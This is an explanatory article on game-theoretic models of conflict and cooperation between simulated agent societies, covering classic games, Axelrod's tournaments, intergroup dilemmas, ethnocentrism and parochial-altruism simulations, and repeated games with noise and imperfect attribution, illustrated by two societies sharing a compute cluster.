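# Game-theoretic models of conflict and cooperation between simulated societies of AI agents

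## Societies of AI agents as players in a game

Researchers can study conflict and cooperation by simulating societies of AI agents and analysing what happens as a game. They place two or more societies in a shared environment and let them trade, bargain, share resources or fight. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. A society is a group of agents that interact with each other and, as a group or through individual members, with another group. Game theory suits the subject because no society controls its own results alone. As Easley and Kleinberg (2010) explain in the textbook chapter *Evolutionary Game Theory*, what each player in a game gets depends on what all the players decide.

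The analysis relies mainly on four terms. A player is an agent or a whole society that makes a choice. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing, which can be as simple as "always share" or can depend on everything that has happened so far. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

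An equilibrium can be bad for every player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens by defining the field as the study of how interactions between rational players produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. An equilibrium also does not reliably predict what agents will do. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents running on large language models played two standard games, one about sharing network capacity and one about competing firms. They tended to cooperate instead of settling into the Nash equilibrium, at least when the prompts covered several rounds and did not frame the game as zero-sum. The result also varied with the prompt and the model.

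Suppose two societies of software agents, Blue and Gold, run on the same cluster of machines. In each round the cluster supplies one pool of 100 units of computing time, and each society gets 50 by default. A job takes 16 units, so 50 is enough for three. For now, each society acts as a single player, which hides any disagreement inside it.

### Three games over one pool

Suppose that a society can either keep to its 50 units or flood the queue with requests. If Blue floods and Gold does not, Blue gets 85 units and finishes five jobs, while Gold's remaining 15 units are too few for even one. If both flood, their jobs keep interrupting each other and 60 units go to waste. Each society then has 20 useful units and finishes one job. With finished jobs as payoffs, and Blue's payoff first in each cell, the result is a prisoner's dilemma:

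| | Gold keeps to 50 | Gold floods |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue keeps to 50** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Blue floods** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Gold keeps to its share, Blue gets 5 by flooding and 3 by restraint. If Gold floods, Blue gets 1 by flooding and 0 by restraint. Blue therefore does better by flooding whatever Gold does, and the same holds for Gold, so both flood and finish one job each when they could have finished three. Any payoffs ranked in the same order give the same result in a single round. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. A promise of restraint would not help by itself, because it does not change the payoffs. Cooperation in this game means giving up two extra jobs that would have left the other side with three fewer. Conflict means waste, which can happen without either side attacking the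 other.

The stag hunt looks similar but works differently. Its name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In this version, the cluster enforces the 50-unit limit, so flooding is impossible, and there is a joint project that needs all 100 units and is worth four jobs to each society. If only one society commits its half, it gets nothing. A society that runs its own jobs finishes three whatever the other does.

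| | Gold joins | Gold works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue joins** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Blue works alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, neither society gains by exploiting the other. Working together and working apart are both equilibria, and which one the societies reach depends on trust. Blue does better to join only if the chance that Gold joins is above three in four, because at that chance the expected payoff from joining (4 × ¾) equals the 3 it gets by working alone. If Blue has no idea what Gold will do and treats both choices as equally likely, it should work alone. Both societies want to cooperate, but they may fail to if either doubts that the other will join. Some game theorists, including Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, object to the prisoner's dilemma as a model of cooperation problems because its cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium, so the "problem" has no solution.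 That objection does not apply to the stag hunt, where cooperation is an equilibrium.

Neither table contains a fight. Hawk-Dove does. John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed it in 1973 as a model of contests between animals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* sets out its assumptions. Two individuals compete for a resource of value V. A Hawk fights until it is injured or the other side backs down; a Dove retreats from any attack. Two Doves share. Two Hawks fight, each with an even chance of winning V or suffering an injury that costs C, so each can expect (V − C)/2. Let the prize be the whole pool, V = 100, and let a lost fight destroy machines and stored work worth 200 units. The payoffs are now in units of computing time:

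| | Gold plays Hawk | Gold plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue plays Hawk** | −50, −50 | 100, 0 |
| **Blue plays Dove** | 0, 100 | 50, 50 |

In the Hawk-Dove game, a society does best to give way to a Hawk, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it does best to defect against a defector. The game has two equilibria in which one society takes everything and the other submits, and a third in which each side randomises. The societies can therefore be at peace without cooperating, as when one submits to the other. Cooperation requires sharing, which is unstable because either side could gain 50 units by switching to Hawk. The danger is that both societies play Hawk because each expects the other to back down.

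The cost of fighting, C, determines which game the societies are playing. If C falls from 200 to 40, two Hawks get 30 each. Hawk then has the higher payoff whatever the other society plays, and the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma (100 > 50 > 30 > 0). A researcher who sees Blue and Gold fail to share therefore still has to find out why, because better information about each other's intentions might lead them to share in a stag hunt but do nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

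### Selection, and what the agents are

These models do not require agents that reason. Suppose a large population of agents meets in random pairs, and after each round agents copy the strategies that earned more. Successful strategies then spread. This process is called selection here, whether the copying happens through genes, imitation or a change of custom. Selection favours strategies that earn more than the others in the population, which can leave everyone poorer. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if 90% of agents cooperate, a cooperator earns 2.7 on average and a defector 4.6. Defectors earn more at every other mix as well, so cooperators die out, and average earnings fall from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects. In the stag hunt, joint work spreads only if more than three quarters of the population already practise it. In Hawk-Dove with these numbers, the population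 settles at half Hawks and half Doves, where both earn 25, half of what a population of Doves would get.

The agents come in three kinds. An agent with fixed rules follows instructions a researcher wrote in advance. A learning program shifts over many rounds towards the choices that have earned it more. A language-model agent chooses its actions by prompting a large language model. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes the typical design of such an agent, which has a stable profile, a memory that accumulates over time and a step for reasoning and reflection. The three kinds behave differently enough that a result from one may not hold for another.

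### From computer tournaments to artificial villages

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments that became the model for the field. He invited people to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The first tournament drew 14 entries. The winner was Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. The second tournament had 63 strategies and the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but Axelrod no longer told entrants how long a match would last. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, forgiving, not trying to outscore its opponent, and being easy to understand.

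Tit for tat's win in Axelrod's second tournament has held up better than the lesson drawn from it. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code to run on modern machines and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat came first in about 63% of the repetitions. A similar but more elaborate strategy by Otto Borufsen won nearly a third, and could well have won in 1980 by chance. Tit for tat also faced a friendly field, since many entrants knew how the first tournament had ended and wrote programs to get on well with it. The average rate of cooperation was 75%. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, tit for tat lost its lead. In a field of 272 strategies, those trained by algorithms took most of the top places. A strategy's success depends on its opponents as well as on the strategy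 itself, and the same caution applies to any claim that one type of society "wins".

The artificial societies of the 1990s placed agents in a simulated world, which Axelrod's programs had lacked. In Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996, agents on a grid move to the richest patch of sugar they can see, burn some sugar at every step and die when they run out. *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, by Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, recounts that wealth becomes very unequally distributed, although no rule specifies inequality. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a language model instead of fixed rules to control 25 agents in a virtual village. The agents formed routines, held conversations and organised a Valentine's Day party, which *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites as behaviour that nobody had programmed.

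Work since then has come closer to Blue and Gold. GovSim, from 2024, had language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of overuse. That paper adds a ruler, an agent with the formal right to seize everything left in the pool. *The Energy Society* (2026) provides an environment for studying cooperation among agents under pressure to survive.

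### Three purposes

Researchers build these societies for different reasons, and the reason determines what would count as a good simulation.

One purpose of these simulations is to test theories of conflict. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), for instance, uses simulated people to test whether a perceived threat to a group's material interests causes hostility towards another group. Experiments on real groups are slow and expensive, and provoking a serious conflict for research would be unethical. But the agents are then proxies for human beings, a use that *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) examines, and the test is only as reliable as their resemblance to people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) treats the step from simulated results to real-world phenomena as a major open question. *Too Human to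 Model* (2025) argues that lifelike agents make outcomes harder to explain, because it becomes unclear which individual behaviour produced the result for the group. Simple agents with fixed rules may well be better for testing a theory about a single mechanism.

Researchers can also use simulations to predict how AI systems will behave. The agents themselves are then the subject of study, so it hardly matters whether they resemble people. Zhang and colleagues argue for studying agents this way, by observing what they do in particular settings, intervening, and seeing what changes. The model, prompt and memory must match those of the system intended for deployment. Tournaments between fixed rules are of little help in predicting how such a system will behave.

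The remaining purpose is to reason about relations between humans and AI systems, or between species. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* tests whether language-model agents favour their own group when only a label separates it from the other, and how that changes when the other group is described as "human" instead of "agent". Such a test can provide evidence about how agents treat people, but not about how people would respond, since the humans in it are only words in a prompt. Analogies with species need similar care. Hawk and Dove are two ways of behaving within one species, and Memorial University's teaching page *Evolutionary Game Theory* warns that the game does not model competition between two species.

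Moroni and colleagues' own experiment illustrates how much the purpose matters. Theories of kin selection predict that animals will spare their relatives and attack strangers, and earlier models with fixed rules reproduced that pattern. Moroni and colleagues gave each agent in a Sugarscape world a number as its gene, and stated in the prompt that a larger difference between two agents' genes makes them more aggressive towards each other. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old OpenAI model. Genetic difference explained less than 0.1% of the variation in their decisions to attack. This result is useful to a designer who hopes to control agents' hostility with one sentence in a prompt, because the sentence had almost no effect in this model and this world. It is not evidence against kin selection, because no history of rivalry between kin shaped GPT-4o-mini's choices.

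## Choosing the players: whole societies or their members

In the tables so far, Blue and Gold each make a single choice, as though all of a society's agents wanted the same thing. This is a unitary-actor model, which treats a society as one player with one set of preferences. Its advantage is that the game stays small enough to solve. Two players with two options each produce four outcomes, few enough to check by hand. If each society has three agents that choose separately between the same two options, there are 64 outcomes, and with ten agents on each side there are more than a million.

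Treating a whole society as one player assumes that its members all rank the possible outcomes in the same way. Goren and Bornstein (2000), in *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, point out that researchers have made this assumption by modelling superpower confrontations and labour disputes as two-player games. But members of a group often rank the outcomes differently. For example, when a union wins a pay rise, workers who didn't strike get it too, so each worker has a reason to leave the striking to others.

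Groups also tend to be more competitive and less cooperative with each other than individuals who face the same payoffs. Insko, Schopler and colleagues (1994) examined this difference in three versions of the prisoner's dilemma in *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. A researcher therefore can't assume that a result about two people will hold for two societies.

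Treating a society as one player is sometimes correct for software. If one scheduler issues all of Blue's requests, Blue is one player no matter how many programs run under it. The assumption is harder to justify when the agents make their own decisions.

### Keeping or spending a token

The psychologist Gary Bornstein designed the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, a game with one conflict between two groups and another within each group. His *Intergroup conflict* describes a wider family of "team games" that combine both levels.

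Suppose Blue and Gold have three agents each. Every agent holds a token worth 2 units of its own computing time, which it can keep or spend on extra requests to the shared queue. When a Blue agent spends its token, 3 units move from Gold's half of the pool to Blue's. Each society divides its gain or loss equally among its agents, so each Blue agent gains 1 unit and each Gold agent loses 1. Spending a Gold token has the reverse effect. The table shows one Blue agent's payoff relative to when nobody spends a token.

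| | No other Blue agent spends | One other spends | Both others spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its token; Gold spends none** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Spends its token; Gold spends none** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Keeps its token; Gold spends three** | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| **Spends its token; Gold spends three** | −4 | −3 | −2 |

Goren and Bornstein define the game by three properties, all of which hold for these numbers. First, an agent always does better to keep its token, because spending it costs 2 units and returns only 1. Second, whatever the other society does, the members of a society do better if all of them spend than if none does, because each pays 2 and receives 3. Third, if all six agents spend, the transfers cancel out and everyone is 2 units poorer than if all had kept their tokens.

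Now suppose that each society acts as one player and either spends all of its tokens or none. The payoffs per agent, with Blue's first, are these:

| | Gold spends none | Gold spends three |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue spends none** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **Blue spends three** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

When the two societies are the players, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round both spend everything. If the six agents are modeled as separate players with the same payoffs, the prediction is that nobody spends anything, because neither society can get its members to fight. A researcher who measures only the amount of conflict will therefore get a result determined by the choice of players.

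A society can also fight when most of its members would be better off at peace, and a model needs members to show this. Suppose one Blue agent controls its society's queue. It orders the other two to spend their tokens, keeps its own, and takes all 6 units they win from Gold. The ruler gains 6 and its two subjects lose 2 each. Blue's total rises by 2, so a unitary-actor model that adds up the members' payoffs correctly predicts the attack. But that model leaves out the two subjects' losses, so it can't show that the attack would stop if they could refuse. *Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma with Intragroup Power Dynamics* describes such situations as two-level games, in which factions inside a group try to influence its policy while its leaders try to do better than other groups and still satisfy their own constituents.

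### When members can talk

Goren and Bornstein studied how people play this game over repeated rounds. They recruited 120 students in Jerusalem and divided them into 20 cohorts of six, each with two teams of three. Every cohort played 60 rounds without knowing how many there would be. In half of the cohorts, teammates could talk to each other before each round, but nobody could talk to the other team.

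Without discussion, players contributed 25% of the time on average, and the rate fell as they learned that contributing was not worthwhile. With discussion, the average was 63%, but hardly any sessions were close to it. In four of the ten sessions with discussion, both teams eventually stopped contributing. In three, they approached full conflict, with nearly everyone contributing in nearly every round. The other three stayed in between.

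The peaceful teams played something like tit for tat as groups. Their members contributed 4% of the time after a round in which the other team had contributed nothing, and 86% of the time after a round in which it had made at least one contribution. In the competitive sessions, team members contributed 87% of the time even when the other team had just contributed nothing.

How a team offered peace also seems to have mattered. An offer worked when a team went from three contributors to none in a single round, but a cut from three to two or one usually failed. Goren and Bornstein suggest that a partial cut looks to the other team like one member shirking, and a team that suspects its rival is losing cohesion does best to press its advantage. On this account, a group must be cohesive before it can make peace, because only a group that could retaliate gives the other side a reason to stop. Consistent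 with this, players in the peaceful sessions never voiced distrust of their own teammates. The evidence is fairly thin, however, because only ten sessions included discussion, Goren and Bornstein sorted them by outcome afterwards, and the difference in the number of signalling attempts was not statistically significant.

The experiment implies that low spending in a simulation can mean either that the societies have learned to reciprocate or that they can't mobilise their members. A researcher can only tell which by checking how each side responds to the other's choice in the previous round. The experiment also suggests that a unitary-actor model is a fair approximation when a society's members confer before each decision, since teams whose members talked before every round acted much more like single players than teams whose members couldn't talk.

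### Helping without harming

In Bornstein's original game, an agent can help its group only by hurting the other one. If a Blue agent spends its token, an observer can't tell whether it wanted to help Blue or hurt Gold. *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) separated the two motives by adding a second pool, where a contribution helps the contributor's group without affecting the other group.

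In the running example, the new option could be an improvement to Blue's shared software. A Blue agent that spends its token on this gives each of the three Blue agents 1 unit. The agent ends up 1 unit down and its two teammates are each 1 unit up, the same as when it floods the queue, but Gold's agents keep their share. An agent that cares only about itself and its society should therefore be indifferent between the two pools, and one that chooses the harmful pool must want something more, such as to see Gold worse off or to come out ahead of it. If all six agents choose the harmless pool, everyone gains 1 unit, which is better than the peace in which nobody spends.

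The participants contributed almost exclusively to the harmless pool. When group members talked before play, they contributed more to their group but did no more harm to the other side. This casts some doubt on how hostile the players in the earlier experiment were. Many of those who drove their sessions to full conflict may have acted out of loyalty to their teammates, whom they could help only by harming the other side.

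The result probably depends on the fact that harming the other group doesn't protect one's own. In this game, taking units from Gold doesn't reduce what Gold can take from Blue. In an arms race it would, and people might then choose differently. Some disputes also offer no harmless option, because whatever one side gains the other must lose. But designers should know that if simulated agents can only attack or do nothing, the simulation will record every act of loyalty as aggression.

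### Favouritism on a grid

These experiments put people into groups and observed how they behaved. Evolutionary simulations let researchers study an earlier stage, when a population has visible groups but no settled way of treating them. In the best-known example, a model that Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published in 2006, the players are individual agents rather than societies. Each agent carries one of four coloured tags and two inherited rules, which fix whether it cooperates with neighbours of its own colour and whether it cooperates with neighbours of other colours. An agent can therefore cooperate with everyone, with no one, only with its own colour or only with the others. Hammond and Axelrod called the strategy of cooperating only with one's own colour ethnocentric. It is an extreme form of in-group favouritism, which means giving members of one's own group more than comparable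 outsiders.

De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015), in *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*, replicated the model and describe how it runs. The agents live on a grid whose edges wrap round, so that each site has four neighbours. At every step:

1. A new agent with random traits appears on an empty site.
2. Each agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of its neighbours. Cooperating costs 0.01 and gives the neighbour 0.03.
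3. Each agent gets a chance to reproduce, with a probability of 0.12 plus whatever it gained or lost in the games. Its offspring takes an empty neighbouring site and inherits its tag and rules, with a 0.5% chance of mutation in each trait.
4. Each agent dies with a probability of 0.1.

In Hammond and Axelrod's runs, ethnocentric agents eventually made up about three quarters of the population. De and colleagues got the same pattern, in which agents that cooperate with everyone are briefly common at the start before the ethnocentric ones take over.

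Clusters of cooperators grow faster than clusters of defectors. An agent that exchanges help with four neighbours of its own colour has a 20% chance of reproducing at each step (0.12 + 4 × 0.02), while an agent surrounded by defectors has a 12% chance. Where two cooperating clusters meet, an ethnocentric agent may border an agent of another colour that cooperates with everyone. If each also exchanges help with three neighbours of its own colour, the ethnocentric agent has a 21% chance, because it receives help across the border and gives none, and the other agent has a 17% chance. Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev, in *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?*, attribute the victory of the ethnocentric agents to this kind of exploitation along the borders between groups as the grid fills up.

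The result requires local interaction and local reproduction. Because offspring settle next to their parents and inherit both tag and rules, a neighbour of the same colour is usually a close relative with the same strategy. The tag therefore indicates kinship more than membership in an arbitrary group, which makes the model less informative about prejudice between groups that have little to do with descent. Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, argues that the model does little to advance the understanding of ethnocentrism. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, removed the groups from the model and found that even more cooperation evolved. That undermines Hammond and Axelrod's claim that favouritism sustains cooperation among their agents, but not their finding that favouritism spreads once visible tags exist. But Bausch also found the results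 sensitive to assumptions about geography.

De and colleagues also let agents move and remember past encounters, so that an agent could judge a neighbour by that neighbour's own record or by its group's record. When nobody moved, 75% of agents still judged by group after 30,000 steps, so memory alone did not displace favouritism. When more than 2% of agents moved to a random empty site at each step, about 80% judged individuals, and most of those played tit for tat. Movement broke up the clusters, so agents of one colour no longer shared a strategy and an agent's colour was of little use in predicting how it would act.

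When movement rose above 10%, most agents defected against everyone, so more movement is not always better. De and colleagues also report that people in US states with more newcomers are less likely to agree that Americans should always buy American products. This only weakly supports the model, because states differ in many other ways and preferring domestic goods is a loose measure of hostility.

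*Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations* (2015) allows agents from different groups to have offspring together, which can overcome favouritism towards their own group. None of these models shows whether language-model agents favour their own group, because such agents did not inherit two fixed rules from a neighbour.

### How war and altruism can evolve together

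Hammond and Axelrod's agents withhold help from outsiders but never attack them. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles added war in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), which asks how two traits could evolve when selection for higher payoffs should remove both. An altruist gives up some of its own payoff to benefit its group. A parochial agent is hostile to other groups and so misses out on trade with them. Choi and Bowles propose that neither trait could survive alone, but that the two could evolve together.

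The model has 20 groups of 26 agents. Each agent is either altruistic or not and either parochial or tolerant, which makes four types. An altruist contributes 0.01 to a public good worth 0.02 that all 26 members share, so it gets back less than a tenth of its contribution. Tolerant agents gain from peaceful contact with another group, by up to 0.026 per generation if everyone in that group is tolerant too. Only parochial altruists fight, because parochial agents who aren't altruistic won't risk their lives for the group.

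*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), a supplement by Choi and Bowles, gives the rules for a meeting between two groups. The chance that the meeting is peaceful equals the chance that two members, one drawn at random from each group, are both tolerant. If the meeting is hostile, the probability of war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. For example, if 70% of Blue and 40% of Gold are parochial altruists, a hostile meeting leads to war 30% of the time. Blue then wins with a probability of 65%, and otherwise the war is a draw. Either way, each fighter on both sides has a 14% chance of dying. If Blue wins, each surviving member of Gold also dies with a probability of 75% (2.5 times the difference in shares), and the winners' offspring replace the dead on both sides. After the wars, agents reproduce in proportion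 to their payoffs, and a quarter of each group migrates.

Choi and Bowles started with a population of tolerant non-altruists and repeated the cycle for 50,000 generations. The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In one, parochial altruists made up two thirds of the population on average and three quarters of meetings were hostile. In the other, they made up 4% and most agents were tolerant non-altruists. The switch from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

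Even in the peaceful state, 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. A small parochial minority is enough to cause this, because a meeting in the model is peaceful only if both members are tolerant. If 15% of each group is parochial, the chance that both are tolerant is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, so 28% of meetings are hostile even though 85% of agents in each group would gain from contact. A unitary-actor model could not reproduce this because it would have to give each group a single attitude.

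Choi and Bowles calculate that a parochial altruist would expect more offspring if it switched to another type, even allowing for the greater risk that its group would lose a war. Parochial altruists therefore become less common within every group, but the trait survives because wars mostly take place between unequal groups, and the group with more parochial altruists wins and takes over the losers' site.

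The result therefore depends on war being frequent and deadly enough to make up for those losses. In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. Choi and Bowles compare this with an estimate for early humans that is more than three times as high and conclude that they have not assumed an implausible amount of war. The estimate comes from an earlier paper by Bowles, so it is not an independent check. If early humans fought much less than he thinks, the model would explain less.

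The result also depends on small groups and limited migration. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021) explain in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* that selection between groups works on the differences between them, and small groups stray further from the average by chance. If half of a large population are parochial altruists and groups form at random, the share of parochial altruists will differ by about 11 percentage points on average between two groups of 26, but by only 3.5 between two groups of 260. Under Choi and Bowles's rules, the smaller difference alone would make wars about a third as common. Migration also shrinks the differences because it mixes the groups. When Choi and Bowles raised either the group size or the migration rate, both war deaths and parochial altruists became rarer. Still, the mechanism can withstand a fair amount of mixing, since they set migration at 25% per generation.

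In *Some Results on Ethnic Conflicts Based on Evolutionary Game Simulation*, Qin, Yi and colleagues (2014) used a variant with 18 groups of 30 agents to test the effect of removing every parochial agent at once. The rate of conflict fell from 0.36 to 0.20 over the next hundred generations and then returned to 0.35. Only large and repeated additions of tolerant agents kept it close to zero. The paper is minor and goes much too far in applying this model to policy on ethnic identity. The rebound makes sense, though, because payoffs and mutation in the model keep producing the trait that was removed.

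Choi and Bowles acknowledge that they have no evidence that genes for their two traits exist. They also say that any conclusion about people today would have to include cultural learning, since teaching and experience can redirect or override hostility to outsiders. Their simulation shows only that war and altruism could have evolved together. A separate question is whether rivalry also strengthens cooperation among agents that meet repeatedly, an effect researchers call super-additive cooperation.

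### A test for the choice

A researcher who is unsure whether to model whole societies or their members can start with the unitary-actor model, then let members refuse, leave or form factions, adding one option at a time with the same payoffs to see whether the result changes. Refusal reverses the prediction in the single-round token game, where six agents that are free to keep their tokens never fight. Freedom to move changed which strategy won in De and colleagues' simulation. In the example of the Blue ruler, the attack depends on two agents being unable to form a faction against it. If none of these options changes the result, there is no reason to prefer the larger model, because the unitary-actor model gives the same answer with fewer assumptions.

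A researcher can also test the choice of players against records of real behaviour, where these exist. DeDeo, Krakauer and Flack (2010), in *Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict*, did this using 1,096 fights among 48 adult macaques in a research compound. They compared three accounts of how one fight leads to the next. A monkey might join a fight because a particular individual had just fought, or because a particular pair had, or two monkeys might join together in response to one individual. For each account, they estimated these tendencies from the data, simulated a long series of fights and compared the sizes of the simulated fights with those of the real ones.

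The simulated fights stayed too small when single monkeys reacted to single monkeys, and spread to almost the whole group when pairs reacted together. The simulation came close to the real fights only when single monkeys reacted to pairs, and only if a monkey joined just when every relevant pair in the last fight prompted it to join. Even this version produced too few fights with ten or more participants, so coalitions may have played some part in those. The study concerns fights within one group, but its method would also work on logs of software agents, which are usually more complete than notes on monkeys.

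Whether to model Blue and Gold as two players or as many depends on who can issue requests. Two players are enough if a single scheduler on each side issues them all. If each agent can decide for itself whether to flood the queue, a researcher who still models two players has to show that the agents' freedom doesn't affect the result.

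## Modelling repeated dealings between societies

In a single round of the flooding game, Blue and Gold both flood the queue, and neither has a reason to stop. But societies that share a cluster will meet again, and one that floods now may face retaliation later. A repeated game models this by letting each side's choice depend on what happened earlier. Axelrod (2000) calls the resulting incentive the "shadow of the future" and argues that it gives even egoists a basis for cooperation, as long as they don't know when the game will end.

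The discount factor, written δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a job finished next round is worth 0.9 of a job finished now, and one finished the round after that is worth 0.81. δ can also represent the probability that another round will take place. Experimenters use this second meaning because a laboratory game cannot go on forever. Frechette and Yuksel (2016) describe the standard method, which ends the game at random, so that its expected length depends on the discount factor. A continuation probability of 0.5 gives two rounds on average, and a probability of 0.8 gives five.

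### How patient the societies must be

Game theorists label the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma T, R, P and S. In the flooding game, a society gets T = 5 if only it floods, R = 3 if neither floods, P = 1 if both flood and S = 0 if only the other society floods.

Suppose that Blue shows restraint until Gold floods once, and then floods in every later round. Gold gains T − R = 2 jobs in the round in which it floods. It then loses R − P = 2 jobs in each round after that, and these losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Restraint pays if the losses are at least as large as the gain, which gives the condition

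δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

Tit for tat requires more patience than permanent retaliation because its punishment can last only one round. Gold can flood once, return to restraint, and accept a single round in which Blue retaliates. Gold gets 5 jobs and then 0, instead of 3 and 3, so it gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round. Restraint is at least as good for Gold only if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. The general condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). If δ is 0.6, permanent retaliation would deter Gold from flooding, but tit for tat would not.

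Tit for tat also relies on a threat that a patient player would rather not carry out. If Gold floods, Blue is supposed to retaliate, and the two sides then take turns flooding, so Blue gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If Blue let the offence pass, it would get 3 in every round. As the calculation for Gold showed, a player with δ above 2/3 prefers the steady 3s. The patience that deters Gold from flooding therefore also removes Blue's reason to retaliate. Two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, but only because neither ever has to act on its threat.

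Real players seem to use something like tit for tat. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which noise sometimes changed people's moves and many participants had appeared to play strategies from the tit-for-tat family. They introduced a similar strategy called Payback, which can be part of an equilibrium, and found that it accounted for most of the apparent support for tit for tat. Whether this difference matters in a simulation depends on the type of agent. An agent with fixed rules will retaliate even when retaliating doesn't benefit it, but an agent that reasons or learns may not.

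### Mistakes and forgiveness

Software drops messages and misreads logs, so a society that meant to show restraint may appear to flood. Under permanent retaliation, one such mistake ends the peace for good. If each side makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, the peace lasts about 50 rounds on average.

Two tit-for-tat players recover from a mistake slowly and only by chance. One mistake starts the cycle of alternating retaliation, and a second can either restore cooperation or leave both sides flooding. Over a long enough game, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four cells of the payoff table, however rare the mistakes are. Each then averages 2.25 jobs per round, well short of the 3 from mutual cooperation. This helps explain why tit for tat lost its lead when Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's tournament with 1% of moves flipped.

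The usual remedy is for a society to forgive some offences at random. If Blue lets a flood pass with probability g, Gold's expected loss in the next round falls from 3 jobs to 3(1 − g), and restraint is worthwhile for Gold only if δ ≥ 2/[3(1 − g)]. At δ = 0.9, Gold does better to flood if Blue overlooks more than about one offence in four. Even an extremely patient Gold would exploit Blue if it forgave more than one in three.

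### Blaming the wrong society

With only two societies on the cluster, Blue can tell who flooded the queue. Suppose that several others now share it, among them a society called Silver, and that Blue traces a flood by Gold correctly with probability q. When it does, it retaliates against Gold for good. Otherwise it blames another society or nobody, and its dealings with Gold carry on as before. The gain from a flood is still 2 jobs, but the expected loss shrinks to q times what it was. For these payoffs the condition becomes

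δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

With perfect tracing, the threshold returns to 0.5, or two expected rounds. At q = 0.25, Gold needs a discount factor of at least 0.8, or five expected rounds.

This formula leaves out the chance that Blue punishes Gold when Gold has done nothing. Let f be the chance that this happens in any round in which Gold shows restraint. If only Blue makes such errors, the condition is δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f). The factor of 2 arises because mistaken punishment has two effects. It reduces how much restraint lowers Gold's chance of being punished, and it makes peace less valuable to Gold, since peace may end by mistake anyway.

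| Chance that Blue punishes Gold after a flood (q) | Chance that Blue punishes Gold after restraint (f) | Discount factor Gold needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

When the probability of catching an offender is q = 0.25 and the probability of a false accusation is f = 0.125, no amount of patience is enough to sustain peace. Lowering f by 0.05 reduces the patience required as much as raising q by 0.10, so a designer who wants peace between simulated societies may get more from reducing false accusations than from catching more offenders.

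The probability q also depends on what the other societies do. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) analyses a defender that faces several possible attackers and sees only a noisy signal of whether anyone attacked and who it was. The defender can raise a false alarm, miss an attack or blame the wrong party. In 1998, for example, the US Department of Defense at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks that were actually the work of three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate.

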